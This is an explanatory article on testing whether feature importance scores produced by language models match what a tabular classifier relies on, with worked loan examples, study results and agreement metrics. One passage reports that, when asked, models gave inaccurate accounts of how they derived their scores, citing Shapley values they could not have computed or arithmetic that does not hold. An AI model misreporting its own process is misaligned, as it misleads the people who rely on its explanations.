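# Feature importance scores written by language models: testing whether they explain a tabular classifier, and correcting them

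## What a feature importance score says, and about what

A tabular classifier is a model that sorts the rows of a table into classes. Each row describes one case, such as a loan application or a hospital patient. Each column holds one named fact about the case, such as income, age or blood pressure. The columns the classifier uses as inputs are its features. Most classifiers return a probability, and the lender or doctor picks the cut-off that turns it into a class.

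A feature importance score is a number for how much one column matters, sometimes with a sign for the direction of its effect. Lenders need such numbers because US credit law sets rules for explaining refusals to applicants, and the most accurate classifiers are often too complicated to read. Analysts usually get a measured importance from the classifier itself, either by reading its coefficients or by changing its inputs and recording its outputs. More recently, researchers have asked large language models for the scores. A language model will produce a number for any column, with or without access to the classifier, so anyone checking the number must first establish what it describes.

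Scores also differ in scope. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, separate global explanations, which cover the overall logic of a model, from local ones, which cover its decision on one row. Take an invented loan classifier with four features: credit utilisation (the share of available credit that the applicant has drawn), income, debt ratio and employment length. It computes

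log-odds of default = *b* + 1.5 × utilisation − 1.0 × income + 0.5 × debt ratio + 0 × employment length

The log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of default. They are zero when *p* is 0.5 and positive when *p* is higher. The features are standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are also independent, so knowing an applicant's income doesn't help predict their utilisation. Real loan records are messier. The constant *b* is the log-odds for an applicant who is average on every feature.

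Utilisation has the largest weight and is the most important feature globally, meaning over the whole dataset. But for an applicant with average utilisation and an income two standard deviations below the mean, utilisation adds nothing to the log-odds and income adds 2.0, so income is the most important feature locally.

### Measuring importance from the classifier

The simplest method for a linear model like this one is to read the coefficients. A coefficient's size gives the strength of the feature's influence, and its sign gives the direction (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). For a single row, the analyst multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* for a logistic regression on 39,239 loans from the lending site LendingClub. The products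 and the intercept add up to exactly the classifier's log-odds. Where the software had split one feature into several columns, such as home ownership into mortgage, own, rent and others, they added the products for those columns together before ranking the features.

Coefficients mislead in two common situations. First, a coefficient depends on the feature's units. Measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars makes its coefficient a thousand times smaller, though the classifier is the same. Standardising the features fixes this. Second, and harder to fix, features can be correlated. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that when two features carry much the same information, the coefficients no longer adequately show what each one contributes.

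Permutation importance works on any classifier, linear or not. The analyst shuffles one column among the rows and leaves everything else in place. The column keeps its spread of values but loses its connection with the outcome. Then the analyst compares the classifier's loss (its average prediction error) before and after. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a feature as the ratio of the two:

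reliance = loss with the column scrambled / loss with the column intact

A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means the loss doubles. Employment length in the loan example gets exactly 1 because the classifier multiplies it by zero. Ratios below 1 can occur, such as when a classifier treats a feature as raising the outcome but the feature actually lowers it. The method is global, does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the classifier's output, and needs the true outcomes as well as the classifier's outputs.

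*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the row in question, runs the classifier on each copy, and gives less weight to copies that are further from the original. It then fits a linear model with only a handful of features to those predictions, minimising the weighted squared error. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation.

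Near a loan applicant with an even chance of default, a fit to the classifier's probabilities would give about 0.38 for utilisation, −0.25 for income, 0.13 for debt ratio and 0 for employment length. Near an applicant with a 95 per cent chance, these scores keep their order but shrink to roughly a fifth of their size, because the probability is already close to 1. If the classifier is strongly curved even close to the row, no straight-line fit will describe it well, a limit that Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. In their tests on simple classifiers whose important features were already known, LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those features.

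They also showed that such scores can help people notice a flawed classifier. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME highlight the snowy background, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

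*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts with the average prediction, which is the expected prediction when nothing is known about the row. It then reveals the row's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. These changes can depend on the order, so the calculation is repeated for every possible order. A feature's SHAP value for the row is its average change across all the orders.

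The order in which features are revealed can change how much credit each one gets. Suppose another classifier adds 2 to the log-odds only if utilisation is high *and* income is low, and half of all applicants meet each condition, independently. With nothing revealed, the expected addition is 0.5. For an applicant who meets both conditions, revealing utilisation raises it to 1, and then revealing income raises it to 2, so utilisation gets credit for 0.5 and income for 1. In the opposite order the credits swap. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each feature 0.75. These two values and the starting 0.5 add up to 2.

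The scores always add up this way, which is one of three properties that Lundberg and Lee require. The second is that a missing feature has a score of zero. The third is that if a classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, that feature's score does not fall. They proved that only one method of dividing a prediction additively satisfies all three.

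For a linear model with independent features, the averaging gives a SHAP value equal to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean. The means in the loan example are zero, so an applicant's SHAP value for utilisation is 1.5 times their utilisation, the same product that Geng and colleagues compute from coefficients.

To score a feature over the whole dataset, analysts usually average its absolute SHAP values across rows. If they kept the signs, the values for applicants above and below the mean would cancel out and every feature would score zero. If the features follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations. The mean absolute SHAP values on the log-odds scale are then 1.5 × 0.80 = 1.2 for utilisation, 0.8 for income, 0.4 for debt ratio and 0 for employment length. Correlated features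 would break this agreement between weights and SHAP values, and they make SHAP a less straightforward reference in real tables.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

People reading a list of importance scores often ask whether it looks sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this quality plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, and distinguishes it from faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. Importance scores are faithful if they match how much the classifier relies on each feature.

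A medical project from the mid-1990s shows how far the two can diverge. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system produced a readable rule that patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained the rule in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The project's logistic regression learned the same pattern and gave asthma a negative weight.

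A faithful importance score for asthma in that regression is therefore negative, which any doctor would think absurd. A positive score would misdescribe the model, even though it would look right. The negative score was also the useful one, because it let the researchers see the problem and set the weight to zero or make it positive. They gave up on the neural networks, which were more accurate, because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned to classify them as safe to send home.

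*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) argues that the models correctly estimated how likely a patient with asthma is to survive with usual hospital care, and that the researchers then applied those estimates to patients who would be sent home without that care. This seems right. The negative weight on asthma accurately reflected both the model and the records, but using it to guide admissions would still have been dangerous, so a score can be faithful to a classifier that is unsafe to use.

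Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so they can only report whether the explanation convinces them. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasons.

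They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary with the task and the model. This problem is worst for language models. The loan classifier is a one-line equation, so there is no dispute about what it uses.

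### Three things a language model's score may describe

Suppose someone asks a language model to score the four loan features from −10 to +10, with positive numbers for features that raise the risk of default.

| Feature | Classifier's weight | Mean absolute SHAP value | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | +1.5 | 1.2 | +5 |
| Income | −1.0 | 0.8 | −8 |
| Debt ratio | +0.5 | 0.4 | +9 |
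| Employment length | 0 | 0 | −6 |

A loan officer would probably find the scores in the last column reasonable, since high debt is bad, income is good, and a long spell in one job suggests stability. But the scores match the classifier poorly. The signs are right for the three features that the classifier uses, but their order is exactly reversed, and employment length gets a substantial score even though it has no effect. Whether these mismatches count as mistakes depends on what the scores were meant to describe.

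Feature importance scores may describe the world. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) asked language models to rate from 0 to 1 how important a feature such as blood pressure is for predicting an outcome such as heart failure. Their basic prompt contained no data and no classifier. The loan classifier's behavior can't show that such a names-only score is wrong. For example, people with long careers in one job may default less often, and the classifier may fail to use that fact. Testing the score requires repayment records from the population it is supposed to cover because, as Jeong and colleagues point out, two datasets with identical column names can contain very different patterns. If "matters" means "causes", records alone are not enough. In the pneumonia records, patients with asthma died less often, but something other than asthma protected them.

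The scores may instead describe a separate classifier. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use two examples to show the difference between explaining a model and explaining the data. A refused loan applicant wants to know what drove the bank's decision, so the scores should explain the bank's particular model, including its quirks. A cancer biologist who fits a model to gene measurements wants to know which genes affect a patient's response to a drug, and cares little about the model itself.

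Many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features, as Fisher and colleagues stress, so even perfect knowledge of lending would not tell the applicant which features the bank's model relies on. To separate background knowledge from what a classifier uses, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, took classifiers for diabetes, reoffending and credit risk, removed the most important feature from each (glucose, in the diabetes case) and retrained them. The language model's background knowledge still suggested that the missing feature mattered. When the language model had no tools for querying the classifiers, its explanations became worse at predicting how they would respond to changed inputs. The average score fell from 0.74 to 0.60 according to the paper's tables, or to 0.68 according to its text, where guessing gives 0.5. On diabetes,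 however, the score rose. Retraining also changes a classifier in other ways, so the result only suggests that the language model relied on background knowledge.

A language model can do better than guess from feature names if it is shown examples of the classifier's predictions. *In-Context Explainers* (2023) puts sample cases in the prompt and has the language model explain another model's predictions, which yields an output-based score. The evidence for or against such a score is the classifier's behaviour. The loan classifier's log-odds do not change when an applicant's employment length is changed from one year to twenty, so a score of −6 for employment length is wrong as a description of this classifier.

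Finally, the scores may describe the language model's own predictions. People can give a language model the loan application, ask it how likely a default is, and then ask which features it used. Its answer is a self-reported score, which has to be tested on the language model rather than the loan classifier. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) does this by computing SHAP values from the language model's probability estimates and comparing them with its explanations. This takes a lot of compute because SHAP needs many predictions, and each requires another run of the language model.

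The wording of the question can also make it unclear what a score describes. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) also studies language models as financial classifiers, and its prompt asks what impact a feature "will have on the classification task". A language model could answer that from general knowledge of lending rather than from how it makes its own predictions. The −6 for employment length is ambiguous in the same way. To test it as a self-report, one would ask the language model to estimate the default risk for a batch of applications, then change only the employment length and ask again in a fresh conversation. If the estimates fall as employment gets longer, the negative sign matches the language model's own predictions, even though the loan classifier ignores the column.

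## Asking for scores from feature names alone

The simplest way to get importance scores from a language model is to give it only the names of the outcome and the columns. Nobody has to share any records, which matters to hospitals, and the scores can be ready before anyone has collected data.

Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, tried an early version with GPT-3. They gave it the name and a short description of each column, plus a few worked examples, and asked whether the column was relevant to the outcome. They kept the column if the probability of relevance passed a threshold. They then mixed the columns of two unrelated public tables, such as California house prices and wine quality, to see whether GPT-3 could separate them by name. It separated three of four pairs perfectly. In the fourth, which mixed breast cancer measurements with census records, it kept a few census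 columns that are plausibly relevant to cancer.

### From a column name to a number

Later methods ask the model for a number. Jeong and colleagues built each prompt from a statement of the task, an instruction to reply in a fixed format, and a request to score one column. For the loan table, the prompt would ask for a score between 0 and 1 for how important "debt ratio" is in predicting default, along with reasons. A script extracts the number from the reply and moves on to the next column. *LLM4FS* (2025) describes a prompt that also includes background on the dataset, a column that a person has already scored, and that person's reasoning.

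Language models sometimes reply with column names that aren't in the table. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, used a script that discards these names and keeps every column if nothing usable remains. At most one reply in 24 triggered this fallback. Supplying the exact list of allowed names also helps. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tested this on a related task, in which language models cited the features behind their own recommendations. A measure of how often the cited feature changed between repeated runs fell from 0.93 when the models could word the features freely to 0.24 with a fixed list, partly because paraphrases no longer counted as changes.

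The last step is to repeat the question and average the scores. Jeong and colleagues averaged five replies per column because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave varying replies even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model always pick its most likely next word.

Anyone using this procedure also has to make some choices that affect what the number means:

- **One column at a time, or all together.** A prompt that mentions only debt ratio gives the language model no way to know that the table also contains total debt and income. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the resulting score reflects how useful the column would be by itself. A prompt with all the names allows comparison between them, but a long list may get uneven attention.
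- **Signed or unsigned.** Jeong and colleagues asked for unsigned scores, which correspond to mean absolute SHAP values. A signed score also states a direction. LAAT, a method that trains a classifier to follow such scores, needs that direction. Some columns don't have one: very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, and loan purpose has no order at all.
- **One score per column, or one per category.** Splitting columns such as loan purpose by category before training turns the 20 columns of a well-known German credit table into 61. Jeong and colleagues scored the original 20, so loan purpose got one number, while a linear classifier has a separate weight for each purpose. Scoring every category would fit the classifier's inputs better and would allow signs, at the cost of three times as many prompts.

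### What LLM-Select found

Jeong and colleagues ran the most thorough early test of these scores, using GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama-2. These models date from 2023 and are far behind current ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

LLM-Select compares three ways of asking a language model to judge features by their names. LLM-Score requests a number for each column separately. LLM-Rank puts all the names in one prompt and requests an ordering. LLM-Seq builds up a set of columns one at a time. After the language model picks each column, the researchers train a predictor on the set so far and add its performance to the next prompt. Only LLM-Seq therefore gets some feedback from the data.

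The small-scale test used 14 tables with 7 to 27 named columns each, on subjects such as credit, reoffending, diabetes and house prices. For each method, the researchers trained a simple regression on only the top 10 per cent of columns, then the top 20 per cent, and so on. The main comparison was with the LASSO, a regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of less useful columns to exactly zero. Unlike the language models, the LASSO uses all the training data.

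The table below averages their results over the seven classification tasks. Each figure is roughly the average AUROC over every number of columns kept. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Language model | LLM-Score | LLM-Rank | LLM-Seq |
|---|---|---|---|
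| GPT-4 | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.818 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.790 | 0.820 | 0.796 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.775 | 0.796 | 0.761 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 0.782 | 0.767 | 0.770 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.763 | 0.812 | 0.783 |

The LASSO averaged 0.817 and random selection 0.731, so GPT-4 did as well as the LASSO without seeing any rows. The LASSO beat GPT-4's scores on all seven regression tasks. Some of the margins were narrow, but on a table of basketball statistics, the columns selected using GPT-4's scores led to errors two and a half times as large as the LASSO's. Across all 14 tables, GPT-4's scores beat the LASSO on three and random selection on all 14. Jeong and colleagues call this performance competitive, which seems fair for classification but generous for regression.

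Four of the five language models did better when they ranked the columns than when they scored them one at a time. Ranking brought the smallest Llama-2 almost level with GPT-4. Smaller models may be able to identify roughly which columns matter but be bad at giving a column a numerical score in isolation.

GPT-4's scores also worked well on seven larger tables of about 3,000 columns each. With 30 per cent of the columns kept, they did best overall on four tables of US census survey data. On three tables of intensive care records, they matched HSIC-Lasso, a method that uses the data to select columns.

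More recent comparisons favour methods that use the data. Memar and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on six tables. On the three classification tables, the model kept about 30 per cent of the columns and reached an average AUROC of 0.82, while a conventional method limited to about a third of the columns reached 0.89. The model scored lower even though its prompts included summary statistics such as each column's mean and range.

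Putting raw data in the prompt doesn't easily fix the problem either. *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection* (Li, Tan and Liu, 2024) compared prompts that described a column with prompts that listed sample values of the column and the outcome. Descriptions gave better selections in almost every case, and on classification tasks the sample-value prompts did worse with 128 samples than with 64.

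### What the scores measure

Scores can select good columns without being accurate, as long as they rank the useful columns near the top. Jeong and colleagues therefore also compared the scores from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 with six standard measures of importance. These included mean absolute SHAP values, computed on the test rows for a classifier trained on each table, and the Fisher score, which is high when a feature's class averages are far apart relative to the spread within each class.

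The researchers compared orderings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orderings agree on every pair of features and −1 when they disagree on every pair. The correlations generally rose with the size of the language model, both for SHAP values and for the other measures. The researchers called the correlations for the Llama-2 models "quite low". The scores didn't clearly track any one measure more than the others, so a score of 0.7 can't be read as a SHAP value, a correlation or any other defined quantity.

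Asking a language model how it produced a score doesn't settle the question. Jeong and colleagues asked for the importance of "number of times pregnant" in predicting diabetes, and got 0.7 from GPT-4, 0.6 from GPT-3.5 and 0.8 from the middle-sized Llama-2. They then asked the models how they had arrived at their scores. The Llama-2 models often replied that the score was a Shapley value (the quantity behind SHAP), which can't be computed without data. GPT-3.5 replied that it had started at 0.5, added 0.2 for domain knowledge to get 0.7, and "normalised" that to 0.6 by dividing by 0.7, although the division gives 1. GPT-4 first referred to statistical analysis but, when challenged, replied that it had only drawn on general medical knowledge, which is the most believable of these answers.

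### Repeatability and wording

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scores vary between runs. The data came from social surveys, which are tables with one row per person and one column per question. Six open language models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, scored each question from 0 to 100 for its importance in predicting the answer to a target question. Each prompt contained only one candidate question, and the researchers repeated all the scoring 100 times, or 30 times for the two largest models.

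The rankings agreed only weakly across runs. Each model's average Kendall's W was between 0.25 and 0.5, where 1 means all runs produced the same ranking and a value close to 0 means the rankings had nothing in common. With this many runs, W is close to the average rank correlation between two runs. Some of the disagreement is probably harmless, since a survey has hundreds of questions and the order of the irrelevant ones doesn't matter. The largest Llama model reproduced its ranking almost perfectly for some target questions and badly for others.

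Averaging can fix most of this. If two single runs correlate at *r*, a standard formula from psychological testing (Spearman–Brown) estimates the correlation between two averages of *k* runs each:

correlation of averages = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.25, averaging five runs gives about 0.63 and averaging 100 runs gives about 0.97. But a repeatable score can still be wrong. Fröhling and colleagues averaged the scores over all their runs and used the five top-scored questions to describe each respondent to a language model. The model then predicted the respondents' answers to the target question. Its predictions were better when the five questions were chosen by their correlation with the target in the survey data, and also when the language model picked a set of five directly. The second result fits the table above, where ranking did better than scoring.

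The wording of the prompt also affects the scores, though less for stronger models. Jeong and colleagues changed the scale from 0–1 to 0–10 and to the unusual range 8–24. The order of the features changed for every model, though generally least for the larger ones, whereas scores that reflected a stable judgement would have kept the same order. They also tried adding background, examples and example reasoning to the prompt. No combination helped all the models, and some made GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 worse. GPT-4 was the least sensitive to these additions.

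These studies used models that are small or old by late 2026 standards. Current models may well give more consistent scores. Anyone relying on the scores can easily check this by running each prompt several times and then trying reworded versions.

### Renamed columns and memorised tables

If the scores come from the feature names, they should change when the names are replaced. When Jeong and colleagues replaced the column names with labels such as "feature_1", GPT-4's selections did worse than random selection on 11 of the 14 tables. On the German credit table, the average AUROC dropped from 0.80 to 0.57, compared with 0.70 for random selection.

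Memar and colleagues shuffled the real names so that every column carried another column's name. They hid the names of the dataset and outcome, and kept the number of selected columns fixed. On a table of house prices in Ames, Iowa, the columns selected using the real names gave a predictor that explained 89 per cent of the variation in price, compared with 54 per cent using shuffled names. The language model chose many of the same names both times, but the two selections had no actual columns in common. The summary statistics in the prompt still described the true columns, but they didn't prevent the mistake.

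Using real feature names instead of anonymous labels raised the average share of variation explained from 0.36 to 0.56 on three regression tables, but raised average AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.78 on three classification tables. Hiding the outcome's name may have reduced the benefit of real feature names, since it is hard to judge which features predict an unnamed outcome.

The language model also has to be able to interpret the names. Li and colleagues found that language models handled gene identifiers poorly, so they added each gene's description from a public database to the prompt. For predicting how long lung cancer patients survive, the selected columns gave a concordance (a measure related to AUROC) of 0.657, barely above the 0.652 from randomly selected columns.

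A language model may also recognise a famous public table from its feature names and repeat what people have written about it. Its scores would then look better in a test on that table than on a bank's private records. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers on language models and tables. All five used public datasets that are almost certainly in the training data, and none checked for this. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o reproduced the exact column names of Adult, a table of US census records that researchers have used for decades, and that a Qwen2.5 model identified the dataset by name.

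In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) built a more sensitive test. They hid some values in a real row and had language models choose the true values from five options. In a harder version, the models had to tell the real row from four altered copies. They counted a table as contaminated for a model if it did significantly better than random guessing. Of eight public tables, they flagged Adult, Titanic, Iris and a credit card default dataset for most or all of the models, and the signal generally grew with model size. A model could beat random guessing just by knowing which values are common, so doing so is weak evidence of contamination. Silvestri and colleagues also warn that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has never seen the table.

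Memorisation probably doesn't explain the results of Jeong and colleagues. Four of their small tables appeared after the language models' training data ended, and GPT-4's scores clearly beat random selection on all four. Their intensive care records are not public. Silvestri and colleagues used only one of the same tables, on diabetes, and found no sign of contamination in it, although they didn't test GPT-4.

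### Why the scores can't explain a particular classifier

Suppose the scores were perfectly repeatable and owed nothing to memorised tables. They would still have a basic limit as explanations, which is visible in what goes into each calculation:

names-only score = *M*(feature name, outcome name)

measured importance = *R*(classifier, data, feature)

Here *M* is the language model and *R* is any method of measuring importance. The classifier appears only in the second line, so two classifiers with the same columns and outcome get the same names-only scores, even if they behave differently.

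In the invented loan example, the language model's scores of +5, −8, +9 and −6 fitted the classifier badly. A second lender's classifier might have weights of 0.5 for utilisation, −0.8 for income, 0.9 for debt ratio and −0.6 for employment length. The same scores would fit this classifier perfectly, although the language model had no information about either one. For the language model to tell the two classifiers apart, the prompt would have to include information about their behaviour, such as examples of their outputs.

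Classifiers with the same columns do differ this much in practice. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* compared the SHAP values of language models acting as financial classifiers with those of LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees. The two sets of values agreed on the direction of a feature's effect only 50 to 60 per cent of the time, when 50 per cent would be expected by chance. Two conventional classifiers would probably agree more often.

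A well-trained classifier should rely on what predicts the outcome, so a language model that knows what predicts loan default should still give roughly the right scores for any good loan classifier, even though it has never seen one. Some evidence supports this. In Jeong and colleagues' study, the scores correlated with the SHAP values of trained classifiers, more strongly for larger language models. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* found that LightGBM and three language models not trained on the task mostly relied on the same top features: the loan's grade and sub-grade, its interest rate and the borrower's income. But the order and weighting differed, and two of the language models spread importance more evenly over columns such as loan purpose and home ownership.

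The language model's scores are a reliable explanation of the classifier only if the names describe what the columns contain, the training records resemble the world the language model has read about, the classifier has learned the main patterns in those records, and no two columns carry the same information. A careful team with a clean, familiar dataset may meet all these conditions. But people often want an explanation because they suspect that something has gone wrong, and then they can't assume that the conditions hold.

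Selection bias makes the training records unrepresentative of the wider population. Suppose a lender has always refused applicants with a debt ratio above 40 per cent. Its repayment records cover only people with lower ratios, among whom the ratio may hardly separate good loans from bad, so a classifier trained on them gives it little weight. The language model, which has no information about the refusals, still gives debt ratio a high score. If the lender later drops the rule, a manager who trusts that score will believe the classifier takes heavy debts into account when it barely does.

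Confounding can give a feature's weight the opposite sign from the one its name suggests. For the pneumonia records, a language model asked for a signed score from feature names alone would almost certainly give asthma a positive one, whereas the regression's weight for asthma is negative.

Redundant columns can make a language model's scores differ from the classifier's weights, even when the records are sound and the classifier is accurate. A loan's sub-grade contains its grade, so the grade adds little to a classifier that already has the sub-grade. If two columns in a linear classifier are identical, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. Weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 all give the same output for every applicant. How the classifier splits the weight depends on details of its training, but a language model that scores each column separately will rate both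 highly.

Leaked labels are columns that reveal the outcome because someone filled them in afterwards. Say a lender's table has a column for the date of last contact, and its staff keep calling borrowers who have stopped paying. A late date then almost guarantees a default, so a classifier trained on the table will rely on it heavily but fail on new applicants, who have no such history. Nothing in the name "date of last contact" suggests this, so a language model would probably score it low. Jeong and colleagues removed leaking columns from their census tables before testing, so their good results there come from tables without this problem.

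## Testing whether a score matches the classifier

A language model's scores can fit a classifier well even when the language model had no access to it, so people who want to rely on the scores have to test them. A test has five steps:

1. Choose a reference, meaning a measured importance for the same classifier.
2. Choose a measure of how closely the scores match the reference.
3. Work out what random scores would get on that measure.
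4. Run sanity checks, including cases with a known answer.
5. Report how much the result could vary.

The reference has to measure the same thing as the score. A names-only score covers the whole dataset, so it must be compared with a global reference, such as mean absolute SHAP values, while a score for one applicant must be compared with a local reference.

The numbers are hard to compare because a language model's 9 for debt ratio isn't an amount of log-odds. Most tests therefore compare only the order of the features and their signs, which is also what practitioners look at. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. All but one thought the values from different methods can't be compared directly.

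The invented loan classifier is a convenient reference because its weights and its mean absolute SHAP values put the features in the same order.

| Rank | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit utilisation (+) | Debt ratio (+) |
| 2 | Income (−) | Income (−) |
| 3 | Debt ratio (+) | Employment length (−) |
| 4 | Employment length (0) | Credit utilisation (+) |

### Comparing the order

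Most of the data scientists looked at the top five to ten features of an explanation. Krishna and colleagues turned this habit into two measures, which rank features by the size of their scores and ignore the signs:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-*k* lists / *k*

rank agreement = number of features in both top-*k* lists at the same position / *k*

With *k* = 2, the classifier's list is utilisation and income, and the language model's is debt ratio and income. They share one feature, so feature agreement is 1/2. Income is second in both lists, so rank agreement is also 1/2.

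Feature agreement depends heavily on *k*. In this example, it is 0 for *k* = 1, 1/2 for *k* = 2, 2/3 for *k* = 3 and 1 for *k* = 4, where both lists contain every feature. Anyone who picks *k* after seeing the results can make the scores look good or bad. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a public benchmark for explanation methods, avoids this by averaging over different values of *k*.

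Kendall's τ needs no cut-off, because it uses every pair of features:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four features make six pairs. The language model's ranking matches the classifier's on only two of them: both rankings place income and debt ratio above employment length. So τ = (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33, which is worse than the average of 0 for random rankings.

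### Comparing the signs

The signs look much better. They match on three of the four features, all except employment length.

Raw sign agreement is easy to inflate, though. Suppose nine of a classifier's ten features raise the risk of default, and a language model gives all ten a positive score. It gets 90 per cent of the signs right without distinguishing between any of the features. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

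κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching signs, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if the same signs were shuffled randomly among the features. In the ten-feature case both are 0.9, so κ is 0.

In the loan example, the classifier has two positive weights, one negative and one zero, and the language model gives two positive scores and two negative ones. The expected share is (2/4 × 2/4) + (1/4 × 2/4) + (1/4 × 0) = 0.375, and κ = (0.75 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.6. If the analyst leaves out employment length because the classifier doesn't use it, all three remaining signs match and κ is 1. Unused features are probably best reported separately, since a language model seldom gives a score of exactly zero.

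Scores can have good sign agreement but a bad ranking because the signs are often common knowledge. Almost anyone could guess that debt raises the risk of default and income lowers it. It is much harder to guess whether debt ratio or utilisation has more effect on a particular classifier's estimate, and by how much, yet this can matter more to an applicant. For example, a language model might get both signs right but rank debt ratio above utilisation. If an applicant with an estimated 50 per cent chance of default follows that ranking and cuts their debt ratio by one standard deviation, the classifier's estimate falls to 38 per cent. Cutting utilisation by one standard deviation instead would lower it to 18 per cent.

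Krishna and colleagues define sign agreement more strictly, counting only features that appear in both top-*k* lists with the same sign. With *k* = 2, this gives 1/2 for the loan example, although the language model has the right sign for both features in its list. A low value can therefore mean that the language model listed the wrong features, even if it got their signs right.

### Changing the inputs

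Some classifiers have no coefficients to compare with. An analyst can still add noise to the features that the language model ranks highest and see how far the classifier's output moves. OpenXAI includes two measures of this kind, the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and on unimportant features (PGU):

PGI = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| when *x*′ has noise on the top *k* features

PGU = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| when *x*′ has noise on all the other features

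Here *x* is the original row, *x*′ is a noisy copy, and *f* gives the classifier's probability. A faithful ranking has a high PGI and a low PGU. *In-Context Explainers* uses these measures to test a language model's explanations of neural networks. The paper uses 10,000 noisy copies with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and averages the results over *k* from 1 to 3.

The loan example is easier to calculate in log-odds. When a linear model's inputs get independent noise, each feature adds its squared weight times the noise variance to the variance of the output, as Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, point out. With noise that has a standard deviation of 1, the log-odds move by these standard deviations:

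- language model's top two (debt ratio and income): √(0.5² + 1.0²) = 1.12
- language model's bottom two (employment length and utilisation): √(0² + 1.5²) = 1.50

The features that the language model ranks lowest change the classifier's output more than the ones it ranks highest. A correct ranking would give 1.80 for the top two features and 0.50 for the bottom two.

PGI and PGU are comparable only when they change the same number of features, as they do here. In OpenXAI, random rankings for a logistic regression on the Adult census table, which has 13 features, got a PGI of 0.043 and a PGU of 0.130. The PGU was larger only because it added noise to more columns.

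Bodria and colleagues describe a related family of tests that remove features one by one, in order of claimed importance, and track how much the classifier's performance drops. Most classifiers can't run with a column missing, so the analyst has to fill the gap with another value, and the result depends on which value they choose.

### What random scores would get

If someone ranks *n* features at random, feature agreement for the top *k* is *k*/*n* on average. A feature agreement of 1/2 for the top two of four features is therefore no better than chance. Random ranking also gives an average rank agreement of 1/*n* and an average τ of 0. The table compares the language model's scores with random ones and with a correct set.

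| Measure | Language model | Random average | Correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 feature agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Top-2 rank agreement | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Kendall's τ | −0.33 | 0 | 1 |
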